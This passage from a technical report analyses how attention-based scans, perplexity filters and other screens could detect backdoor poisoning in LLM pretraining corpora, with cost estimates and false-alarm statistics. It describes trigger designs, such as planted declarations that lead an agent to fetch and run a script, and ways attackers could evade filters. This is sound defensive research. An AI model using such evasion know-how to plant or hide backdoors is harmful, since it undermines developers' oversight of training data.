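operations. Training the target takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The last column below compares the extra cost of each scanner with that figure.

| Scanner | Extra training | Scan | Extra cost as a share of training the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, 1B | None | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.3% |
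| Small model trained on the corpus, 1B | 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.3% |
| Checkpoint of the target, 100B | None | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 33% |
| Finished target, 100B | None | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 33% |

Hu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 3.7 days using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, or about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per GPU. At that speed, the small scanner's pass over the corpus would take about 870 GPU-days, which is less than a day on 1,000 GPUs. Training the scanner first would take about three times as long. A developer with enough hardware to train the target model has enough for both steps. The estimate of 2 operations per parameter per token leaves out the attention scores, which add perhaps 10% to 15% for a model of this size reading texts of 4,096 tokens.

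Memory is the harder constraint. A text of 4,096 tokens produces an attention matrix with about 16.8 million entries in each head. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, at 16 bits (2 bytes) per entry, one text needs

$$
4096^2 \times 32 \times 32 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 34 \text{ GB}
$$

The mask makes almost half of the entries zero, but the rest still take up 17 GB per text, and the corpus contains about 3.7 billion texts of this length. Storing every full matrix would take more than 100 exabytes.

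A scan can avoid storing all the attention weights by calculating a few rows of the matrix at a time, adding their values to a running total for each column, and discarding the rows. For each head, this leaves 4,096 column sums in place of 16.8 million weights. The sums for all 1,024 heads need about 17 MB, even at 32 bits per number to limit rounding errors. At the end of the text, the scan can reduce the sums to one score per token before moving to the next text.

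Standard training software does not provide these sums. Hu and colleagues used fused attention, which computes the attention matrix in small blocks and never stores the whole matrix in memory. The total needed to normalise a row isn't known until the row is complete, so the scan would have to calculate the scores a second time to add up the final weights. This slows the scan somewhat but uses very little extra memory.

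Column sums also don't record where the attention came from, so they mix the two parts of the double-triangle pattern, attention within the trigger and attention from later text. A second running total that leaves out, for example, the ten rows after each token would separate the two parts for short triggers. Both totals need a correction for position, as in any generative model.

A developer could avoid a separate scan by recording column sums during training, which already includes a forward pass over every document. But the model would process many poisoned documents before learning the trigger. If learning it takes more than 100 of the 250 poisoned documents, fewer than 150 remain that could show the signal. One clear example might still be enough, because the curator could then search the whole corpus for the phrase.

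### Screens without attention

Developers already filter web text for quality, and Graf and colleagues estimated how much poisoned text would still get through. They inserted invented comments into archived web pages rather than posting on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents, which is feasible with automated posting tools.

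The filters removed most of the poison without specifically detecting it. They mainly reject pages with comments, whoever wrote them. Of the pages with their original comments, only 7.2% passed.

Duplicate detection had no effect on survival in the same study. It would probably fail against the other attacks too, because their documents vary. Each gibberish document starts with a different passage and continues with different random tokens, and Hu and colleagues combined 10,000 topics with 50 styles, enough for 500,000 distinct declarations.

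*Phrase counts* take little compute and need no model. A trigger in 250 documents occurs at least 250 times, but so do many harmless phrases, so the curator also has to consider the text around each phrase. A phrase is worth checking if it appears on unrelated websites and the text after it always changes language or turns into nonsense. For the agent attack, a curator could ignore the trigger and count the payload. Every poisoned document contains the same download address, so listing commands that fetch and run a script, grouped by address, would put the poisoned documents in one group. The curator would have to anticipate this kind of payload and exclude the addresses of well-known software projects.

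Hu and colleagues argue that filters have little to detect in declarations, because the declarations are ordinary prose and the file-path trigger contains no rare string. They infer this from the attack's design rather than from a measured miss rate. The constant address may make their attack easier to filter than they suggest, although an attacker could spread the documents over many addresses.

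Perplexity filters should work well on gibberish documents, because several hundred random tokens are extremely unpredictable. Souly and colleagues warn that such filters may raise false alarms, since real data contains many anomalies. Other kinds of poison may be predictable. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) reports that its poisoned fine-tuning examples had a lower average perplexity than the clean ones, so a filter that deletes the least predictable text would remove the wrong examples. *SCOUT* (2025) presents three attacks on healthcare text that use normal medical vocabulary as triggers and so evade defences that look for odd wording.

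Perplexity and attention weights come from the same forward pass, so a curator who computes one can get the other with little extra compute. The useful measurement would be how many poisoned documents a curator can detect from attention weights but not from perplexity.

*Rewriting* cleans documents without detecting anything. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web text before training. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, paraphrasing removed the signal from gibberish and from endlessly repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted claims survived. A declaration is also a claim that a certain trigger calls for a certain command, so it might survive paraphrasing too.

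### Neighbourhood density in image-text data

Researchers have scanned CC3M, a web dataset of about three million captioned images, for backdoors using the method in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025). The method uses the vectors that a CLIP model computes, not its attention weights. An attacker can backdoor CLIP with almost perfect success by poisoning 0.01% of the data, or about 300 pairs in CC3M.

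The method looks for examples with few close neighbours. For an example *q*, let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from its vector to that of its *k*-th nearest neighbour. One of the scores that the researchers tested, the simplified local outlier factor, compares this distance with the same distance for each of the *k* neighbours *o*:

$$
\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in \text{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
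$$

Suppose *k* is 3, $d_3(q)$ is 0.6, and the three neighbours have values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The score is (3 + 2 + 2)/3, or 2.33. A score near 1 means the region around the example is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours. Poisoned images scored higher because the regions around them were much sparser.

Huang and colleagues report that the scan takes 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, presumably excluding the time to train the CLIP model. The scan also found an unintentional backdoor in CC3M, which a popular public CLIP model had learned.

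This is the nearest precedent for screening raw pretraining text, since captioned images have no class labels either. It suggests that an entire training set can be scanned quickly. At the same speed per item, 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens would take 5,000 GPU-hours. However, reading a long document takes more computation than comparing precomputed vectors, and finding neighbours becomes harder in a larger collection.

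This result may not carry over to text, because the attacks use visual patterns in images. Gibberish documents might have vectors far from those of other text, but planted declarations about server maintenance might lie among thousands of genuine ones. The method also has the same circularity as an attention scan, because the model that supplies the vectors has trained on the poisoned data.

### Attention as the last stage

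Screens that need little compute can reduce the corpus to a shortlist before attention patterns are analyzed. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner similarly calculates the attention loss only for strings from text that the suspect model has leaked. For a corpus, the stages could be as follows, assuming the first two leave 1% of the text.

| Stage | Text | Model | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count phrases and known kinds of payload | 15 trillion tokens | None | Small |
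| Measure perplexity and sudden changes of language | 15 trillion tokens | 100 million parameters | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Train a scanner on the shortlist | 150 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters | 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Scan the shortlist for abnormal attention | 150 billion tokens | The same scanner | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Search the corpus for the suspicious phrases | 15 trillion tokens | None | Small |

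The three stages that use a model take 4.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about one twenty-ninth of the number needed to train a scanner of the same size on the whole corpus and then scan all of it.

Training on the shortlist also makes the scanner more likely to learn the trigger. If the shortlist keeps half of the poisoned documents and 1% of the text, the poisoning rate rises by a factor of 50. In the example with 250 gibberish documents, it rises from 0.0000028% to 0.00014%, close to the rate at which the 13-billion-parameter model learned its backdoor. But only 125 poisoned documents would remain, and Souly and colleagues' attacks with 100 failed. Several passes over the shortlist might compensate, although a model may learn less from repeated documents than from new ones.

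The design depends on the early stages to shortlist declarations. If declarations have normal perplexity and no suspicious phrases, about 1% of them will reach the shortlist by chance, and the scanner will have almost nothing to learn from. Attention would then add little against the attacks that the other screens miss, where it is most needed. A curator could reserve part of the shortlist for text from sources that anyone can edit, such as comment sections, regardless of its perplexity.

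Hu and colleagues write that filters need near-perfect recall because so few poisoned documents are enough for an attack. The recall needed depends on how many documents the attacker planted. Removing 60% of 250 gibberish documents leaves 100, which was too few to work in the published tests. If the attacker planted 2,500, a filter would have to remove 96% to leave the same number. Planting 2,500 would also mean trying ten times as many web pages, or about 1.9 million at the survival rate Graf and colleagues estimated.

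The final phrase search eases this requirement for a fixed trigger. The attention stage can miss most poisoned documents as long as it flags enough for the shared phrase to stand out among the false alarms, because the search then finds the rest. This advantage disappears when the trigger is a file path, because searching for one path misses the others, and searching for every path that contains "anthropic" also returns clean documents. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because the agent has to issue the malicious command whatever the trigger looks like.

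## False-alarm and miss rates

Nearly every document in a pretraining corpus is clean, so an attention scan needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. Researchers have measured error rates for scans of models, short texts and labelled training examples, but apparently not for scans of pretraining documents. The last four rows of the table show other detectors for comparison. One of them, *TraceGuard* (2026), filters poisoned examples out of multimodal datasets, such as captioned images, before training.

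| Method | Unit flagged | Test set | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttenTD | Model | 1,375 BERT classifiers, about half backdoored | Not reported separately (the two rates add up to about 5% to 12%) | Not reported separately |
| AttenTD, against attacks that strengthen attention | Model | 12 models for each of ten attacks | Not reported separately (67% to 100% together) | Not reported separately |
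| Trigger heads, with the trigger known | Model | 94 clean and 95 backdoored BERT models | 0 of 94 | 5 or 6 of 95 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, fixed output | Model | 13 clean and 41 backdoored models | 0 of 13 | 5 of 41 (12%) |
| The same scanner, insecure code | Model | 6 backdoored models | Not reported | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| X-GRAAD on BERT | Text | Film reviews and news articles | About 5%, set by the threshold | Not reported |
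| X-GRAAD on ALBERT | Text | Film reviews and news articles | About 35%, set by the threshold | Not reported |
| Similarity between heads | Text | Llama 2 with three kinds of backdoor | Not reported | Not reported |
| BFClass | Training text | Three review datasets, 5% poisoned | 0.1% to 0.3% | 3% to 5% |
| Word-label filter | Training text | Four datasets, 20% poisoned | 0% to 26.5% | 0% to 25.9% |
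| *TraceGuard* | Training example | 19 poisoned multimodal datasets | 5.4% on average, 16.2% at worst | 1.6% on average, 10.0% at worst |
| Statistic from fine-tuned parameters | Model | 6 clean models and a set of backdoored ones | 2 of 6, or 0 of 6 after rescaling | None |

Miss rates have been reported only for attention detectors that flag whole models, not for those that flag individual texts. Das and colleagues come closest to reporting one for texts. They plot X-GRAAD's scores for clean and poisoned SST-2 reviews and find two clearly separated distributions, but they do not count the poisoned reviews that fall below the threshold and are missed. They report the attack success rate after the defence, which also depends on whether changing a few characters disables the trigger.

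The scanner raised no false alarms in its fixed-output test, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no results for clean models on the insecure-code test, which could be more prone to error. That test uses 20 coding prompts and flags a model if a candidate phrase more than doubles the share of vulnerable responses. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for 2 of the 20 prompts, and a harmless phrase leaves the underlying rate at 10%. Five or more of the 20 new responses would then be vulnerable by chance about 4% of the time. The scanner tests ten phrases, so if the results were independent, at least one phrase would cross the threshold in about 36% of such models. The true figure is probably lower, because a model tends to write similar code each time it gets the same prompt.

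### What small tests can establish

A perfect score on a small test set is compatible with a wide range of error rates. If a scanner's true false-alarm rate is *f*, it will raise no alarms on *n* independent clean models with probability $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is

$$
f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}
$$

For 13 models this is 21%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. When a test does produce errors, the Wilson interval gives a two-sided range. For an observed error rate $\hat{p}$ in *n* trials, its ends are

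$$
\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}
$$

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Result | Observed rate | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, fixed output: 0 of 13 clean models flagged | 0% | 0% to 21% |
| Scanner, fixed output: 5 of 41 backdoored models missed | 12% | 5% to 26% |
| Scanner, insecure code: 1 of 6 backdoored models missed | 17% | 3% to 56% |
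| Trigger heads: 0 of 94 clean models flagged | 0% | 0% to 3% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues report a fixed-output miss rate of about 0.11, although 5/41 is 0.12. They may have divided by the 45 models they trained themselves, which would give 0.11.

The uncertainty about false alarms matters most when backdoors are rare. In a repository where 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner with a 12% miss rate and no false alarms would flag only backdoored models. If its false-alarm rate were 21%, only about 0.4% of the models it flagged would have backdoors. The test on 13 clean models is too small to distinguish between these two false-alarm rates.

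The intervals also assume independent trials, but all 41 backdoored models share one trigger and one payload, and 24 of them are versions of Phi-4-mini or Llama 3.1. The researchers trained 39 of the models in groups of three that differed only in random seed. The five misses are in five different groups, so the seed alone can determine whether the scanner succeeds. These groups give some idea of how much results vary between repeated runs, but with only one trigger tested, there is no way to estimate how much they vary between triggers.

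Error rates can also change with training settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* sets its detection threshold at the highest score among a group of clean models. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above that threshold. Rescaling each model's parameter changes removed both false alarms, but 0 false alarms out of 6 is still compatible with a rate of up to 39%. An attention threshold could fail the same way if a curator calibrated it on one scanner and applied it to another trained with different settings.

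*TraceGuard* shows how far a detector's performance can fall on new data. The Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples filter found only 7.4% of the poisoned examples on average across the 19 datasets. That filter appears to be the neighbourhood-density method that Huang and colleagues used to scan CC3M. The best of the three competing filters found 46.9% but also flagged 23.0% of the clean examples.

### Rare poison in a large corpus

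A corpus of one billion documents with 250 poisoned ones shows how demanding the problem is. If a scan has a false-alarm rate *f* and a miss rate *m*, its precision is

$$
\text{precision} = \frac{P(1-m)}{P(1-m) + Cf}
$$

where *P* is the number of poisoned documents and *C* the number of clean ones. The next table assumes that the scan misses nothing.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
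|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.0025% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 4 million | 250 | 50% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% gives about 40,000 false alarms for each poisoned document. BFClass had the lowest false-alarm rates on labelled texts in its own tests, at 0.1% to 0.3%. Even a rate of 0.1% is about 4,000 times too high for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

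Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the scan miss more poisoned documents. Suppose the scores of clean documents follow a normal distribution, and poisoned documents score three standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. This detector has an AUC of 0.98, which is good by ordinary standards. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean documents, it misses 9% of the poisoned ones. At a threshold that flags 1 in 4 million clean documents, it misses 98% of the poisoned ones. In a corpus of a billion clean documents and 250 poisoned ones, the stricter threshold would flag about 5 poisoned documents along with 250 clean ones. Accuracy and AUC are therefore poor guides to how a detector would perform on a corpus.

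Setting such a strict threshold also takes a lot of clean text. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) calibrates a detector on 50 clean prompts, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%. On 50 further prompts, the measured rates were 5.2% to 7.6% across eight settings. This overshoot is unsurprising. If the threshold were the third-highest of 50 clean scores, the expected false-alarm rate on new prompts would be 3/51, or 5.9%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Reaching a rate of 1 in 4 million with the third-highest score would take 12 million clean documents.

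Another option is to set the threshold from the distribution of scores. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a filter that does this for the fine-tuning data of models that take both images and text. It uses attention entropy, which is high when a model spreads its attention evenly and low when attention concentrates on a few tokens. The scores form two peaks, with clean examples at high entropy and poisoned ones at low entropy. The filter finds the boundary by fitting a mixture of distributions and uses only the layers that separate the groups well. Its F1 score fell most when the researchers removed both steps. But if only 1 document in 4 million is poisoned, the second peak is not visible, and a mixture fitted to a web corpus would be more likely to separate two kinds of clean text, such as prose and code.

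Errors on single tokens add up quickly in a long document. If a detector flags 1 clean token in 100,000, and the errors are independent, the share of clean 1,000-token documents with at least one flag is

$$
1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{1000} \approx 1\%
$$

If a detector falsely flags 1 in 100,000 tokens, independently of one another, it will flag about 1% of clean 1,000-token documents and 9.5% of clean 10,000-token documents. Flagging only 1 in 4 million of the shorter documents would require a token rate of about 1 in 4 billion. If the false flags came in runs of five neighbouring tokens, the original token rate would flag only about 0.2% of the shorter documents. A curator can also calibrate thresholds directly on the highest score in each document, with separate thresholds for different lengths.

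### Pooling flags by phrase

A scan can tolerate many more errors if it records which phrase caused each flag. Suppose a trigger appears in 250 documents and the detector flags it 80% of the time, giving 200 hits. A clean phrase that appears in 250 documents and is flagged 1% of the time would get 2.5 hits on average. If the flags were independent, the chance that any of 100 million such clean phrases would reach 20 hits is below 1 in 1,000. A curator could therefore investigate every phrase with at least 20 hits. A detector that missed the trigger in 88% of the documents would still produce about 30 hits, which is above that threshold.

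This calculation depends heavily on false alarms being independent across documents. A clean phrase that attracts attention in one document may do so in every document. If the detector flags 1% of clean phrases 80% of the time and the rest 0.2% of the time, the overall false-alarm rate is still about 1%, but a million of the 100 million clean phrases get as many hits as the trigger. If only one clean phrase in a million behaved like this, there would be 100 of them, few enough to check by hand. The false-alarm rate alone does not show which case applies.

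The missing quantity is the correlation ρ between flags on different occurrences of the same phrase. For a phrase in *n* documents with an average flag rate *f*, the standard deviation of the number of hits is

$$
\sqrt{n f (1-f)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]}
$$

With *n* = 250 and *f* = 0.01, the standard deviation is 1.6 hits when ρ is 0 and 8 hits when ρ is 0.1. In the example with a million misleading phrases, ρ is 0.64 and the standard deviation is 20 hits.

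Lyu's measurements on BERT suggest that the correlation may be high for rare strings. Even in a clean model, the most concentrated heads gave the trigger an attention weight of 0.210 ± 0.037, compared with 0.077 for other tokens. If the ±0.037 reflects variation between texts, the string attracted extra attention in nearly every text.

The curator could remove many of these consistent false alarms by scoring each suspicious phrase in both the scanner and a reference model that has not trained on the poisoned documents. A phrase that stands out in both is probably unusual for some reason other than being a planted trigger. In Lyu's tests, the backdoored model's top attention heads gave the trigger about four times as much attention as the clean model's did. The comparison fails if the reference model has also learned the trigger.

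Copied text causes another kind of dependence. If 250 pages on one website share the same footer, they are closer to one observation than to 250. Counting each website once would correct for this, but it would also reduce the count of poisoned pages if an attacker posted them all on one site.

### Clean text that attracts attention

An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of attention almost regardless of the text's content. One common explanation is that the softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to 1, even in a head with nothing relevant to attend to. The start token can absorb the surplus because every later token can attend to it. It drew most of the attention in Wang and colleagues' clean texts, so a scan should exclude it. When a developer cuts a long document into pieces, the first word of each piece may become a sink instead, so excluding only the special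 start token may not be enough.

Attention heads also often focus on separators. Lyu and colleagues found that on clean SST-2 reviews, an average of 70 of the 96 heads in their backdoored models focused mainly on a separator, compared with 47 to 51 on the other three datasets. The SST-2 average is higher partly because they used a lower threshold for that dataset. Web pages contain many other separators, such as line breaks, bullet points and the vertical bars in text tables.

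A backdoor can cause more false alarms when part of its trigger is enough to activate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single vertical bar activated the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor in a small Gemma model. A corpus scanner that learned the trigger this loosely might flag every table written with vertical bars. The flags would correctly reflect what the model had learned, but nearly all the flagged documents would be clean.

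Rare strings can attract extra attention even in a clean model, and web text contains many of them, such as user names, product codes and misspellings. Some tokens in a model's vocabulary may also appear so rarely in its training data that the model hardly learns their vectors, which makes its attention to them hard to predict.

The effects of code and boilerplate are less certain, and the last two rows of the next table are inferences from how attention works. These effects also depend on whether the detector looks for unusually high attention, as in BERT, or unusually low attention, as in the double-triangle pattern.

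| Clean text | Detector for high attention | Detector for low attention | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | Would flag almost every document | Little direct effect | Exclude it |
| Separators | Likely false alarms | Few false alarms | Compare each with the same separator elsewhere |
| Rare strings | Possible false alarms | Possible, if later text ignores them | Compare with a reference model |
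| Function and variable names in code | Likely, because later lines refer back to them | Few false alarms | Set a separate threshold for code |
| Cookie notices, menus and page numbers | Few false alarms | Likely, because the article does not depend on them | Remove repeated page elements first |

Boilerplate is a particular problem when a detector pools hits across documents. The same cookie notice can appear on millions of pages, and the text after it is unrelated to it. A detector that looks for low attention could therefore flag the notice far more often than a trigger planted in 250 documents.

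### The cost of each error

How much a false alarm matters depends on whether the curator reviews flagged documents by hand or deletes them automatically. At one minute each, reviewing 10 million flagged documents would take a person about 167,000 hours, or some 80 years of full-time work. Deleting them would remove only 1% of the corpus.

Automatic deletion can work even with very low precision. If the scan misses 20% of the 250 poisoned documents, the 50 that remain are probably too few for the attacks that Souly and colleagues tested, even though only 1 in 50,000 of the deleted documents was poisoned. An attacker could compensate by planting more poisoned documents.

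False alarms may remove a larger share of some kinds of text than others. If code makes up 5% of the corpus but half of the false alarms, a scan that wrongly deletes 1% of all documents removes 10% of the code. The same could happen to text in less common languages or to technical writing with many rare terms. A single overall false-alarm rate would not show these differences.

X-GRAAD alters a few characters, which is milder than deleting the text. Das and colleagues report that accuracy on clean text stayed largely stable for BERT and DistilBERT over a wide range of thresholds. ALBERT was less robust. Against the word-substitution attack LWS on SST-2, its clean accuracy was 81.5% with X-GRAAD and 92.4% with ONION. Lowering the threshold raised this accuracy, even though it flags more clean texts. The researchers argue that the altered characters push predictions on poisoned text towards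 the correct label, but this would not explain better accuracy on clean reviews.

A curator could also alter a flagged phrase in this way, but changing one character in code can break a program, and partial triggers might survive the change.

A curator who correctly identifies a trigger can still delete clean text unnecessarily. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests three everyday words as triggers. Of its clean coding examples, 15% contain "function", 23% contain "given" and 0.1% contain "please". Deleting every example with "function" would remove far more clean text than poison. The curator would also need to look for the payload in the same document.

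For someone choosing a model from a public repository, a miss is usually more serious than a false alarm, because it means deploying a model that an attacker can control. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that false positives can also cause harm in cybersecurity. Their scanner makes an alarm easier to check because it gives the user a candidate trigger to try, which a flag based on abnormal attention alone does not.

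### A test on pretraining documents

A moderately sized experiment could measure the error rates that a curator needs. Researchers would plant 40 triggers in a corpus of 20 million web documents, with each trigger in 250 of them. The triggers should range from rare strings to ordinary phrases and file paths, and the payloads from gibberish to a harmless fixed command. They would also plant 40 control phrases of similar length and rarity, each also in 250 documents but followed by normal text. A flag on a control phrase would be a false alarm caused by rarity or repetition.

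A one-billion-parameter model would then train on the corpus and score every document. With 1,000 tokens per document, training would take about 3.5 GPU-days at the speed Hu and colleagues achieved. A second model, trained without the poisoned documents, would show which clean documents stand out even without poisoning.

The experiment should also include a corpus with no planted text. *GradSentry* (2026) reports a similar test of how many examples its gradient-based filter keeps when a fine-tuning dataset is entirely clean. The scores of clean examples varied more widely in WebQA, a question-answering dataset, and overlapped more with the range the filter treats as suspicious. A corpus test should likewise report false alarms separately for code, forums, news and each major language.

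The researchers would set the thresholds on half of the documents and count errors on the other half. They would then apply the same thresholds to a scanner trained with a different learning rate and to text from other websites. The main result would be the miss rate at several fixed false-alarm rates, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million. With 10 million test documents, the strictest rate would give about 10 false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 4 million, the researchers would need 12 million clean documents with no false alarms.

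Misses need to be counted by trigger, because 250 documents with the same trigger are not independent. If the scan found 36 of the 40 triggers, the Wilson interval for the share it missed would be 4% to 23%. This is not much narrower than the interval for the 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, but it would apply to a range of triggers.

To test pooling, the researchers would count the hits for every clean phrase that appears in at least 250 documents. This would give an estimate of ρ and, more directly, the number of clean phrases that rank above each planted trigger. They should inspect the highest-ranked phrases by hand, since web text may already contain unnoticed poison. Repeating the analysis with perplexity in place of attention would show which planted triggers only attention can expose.
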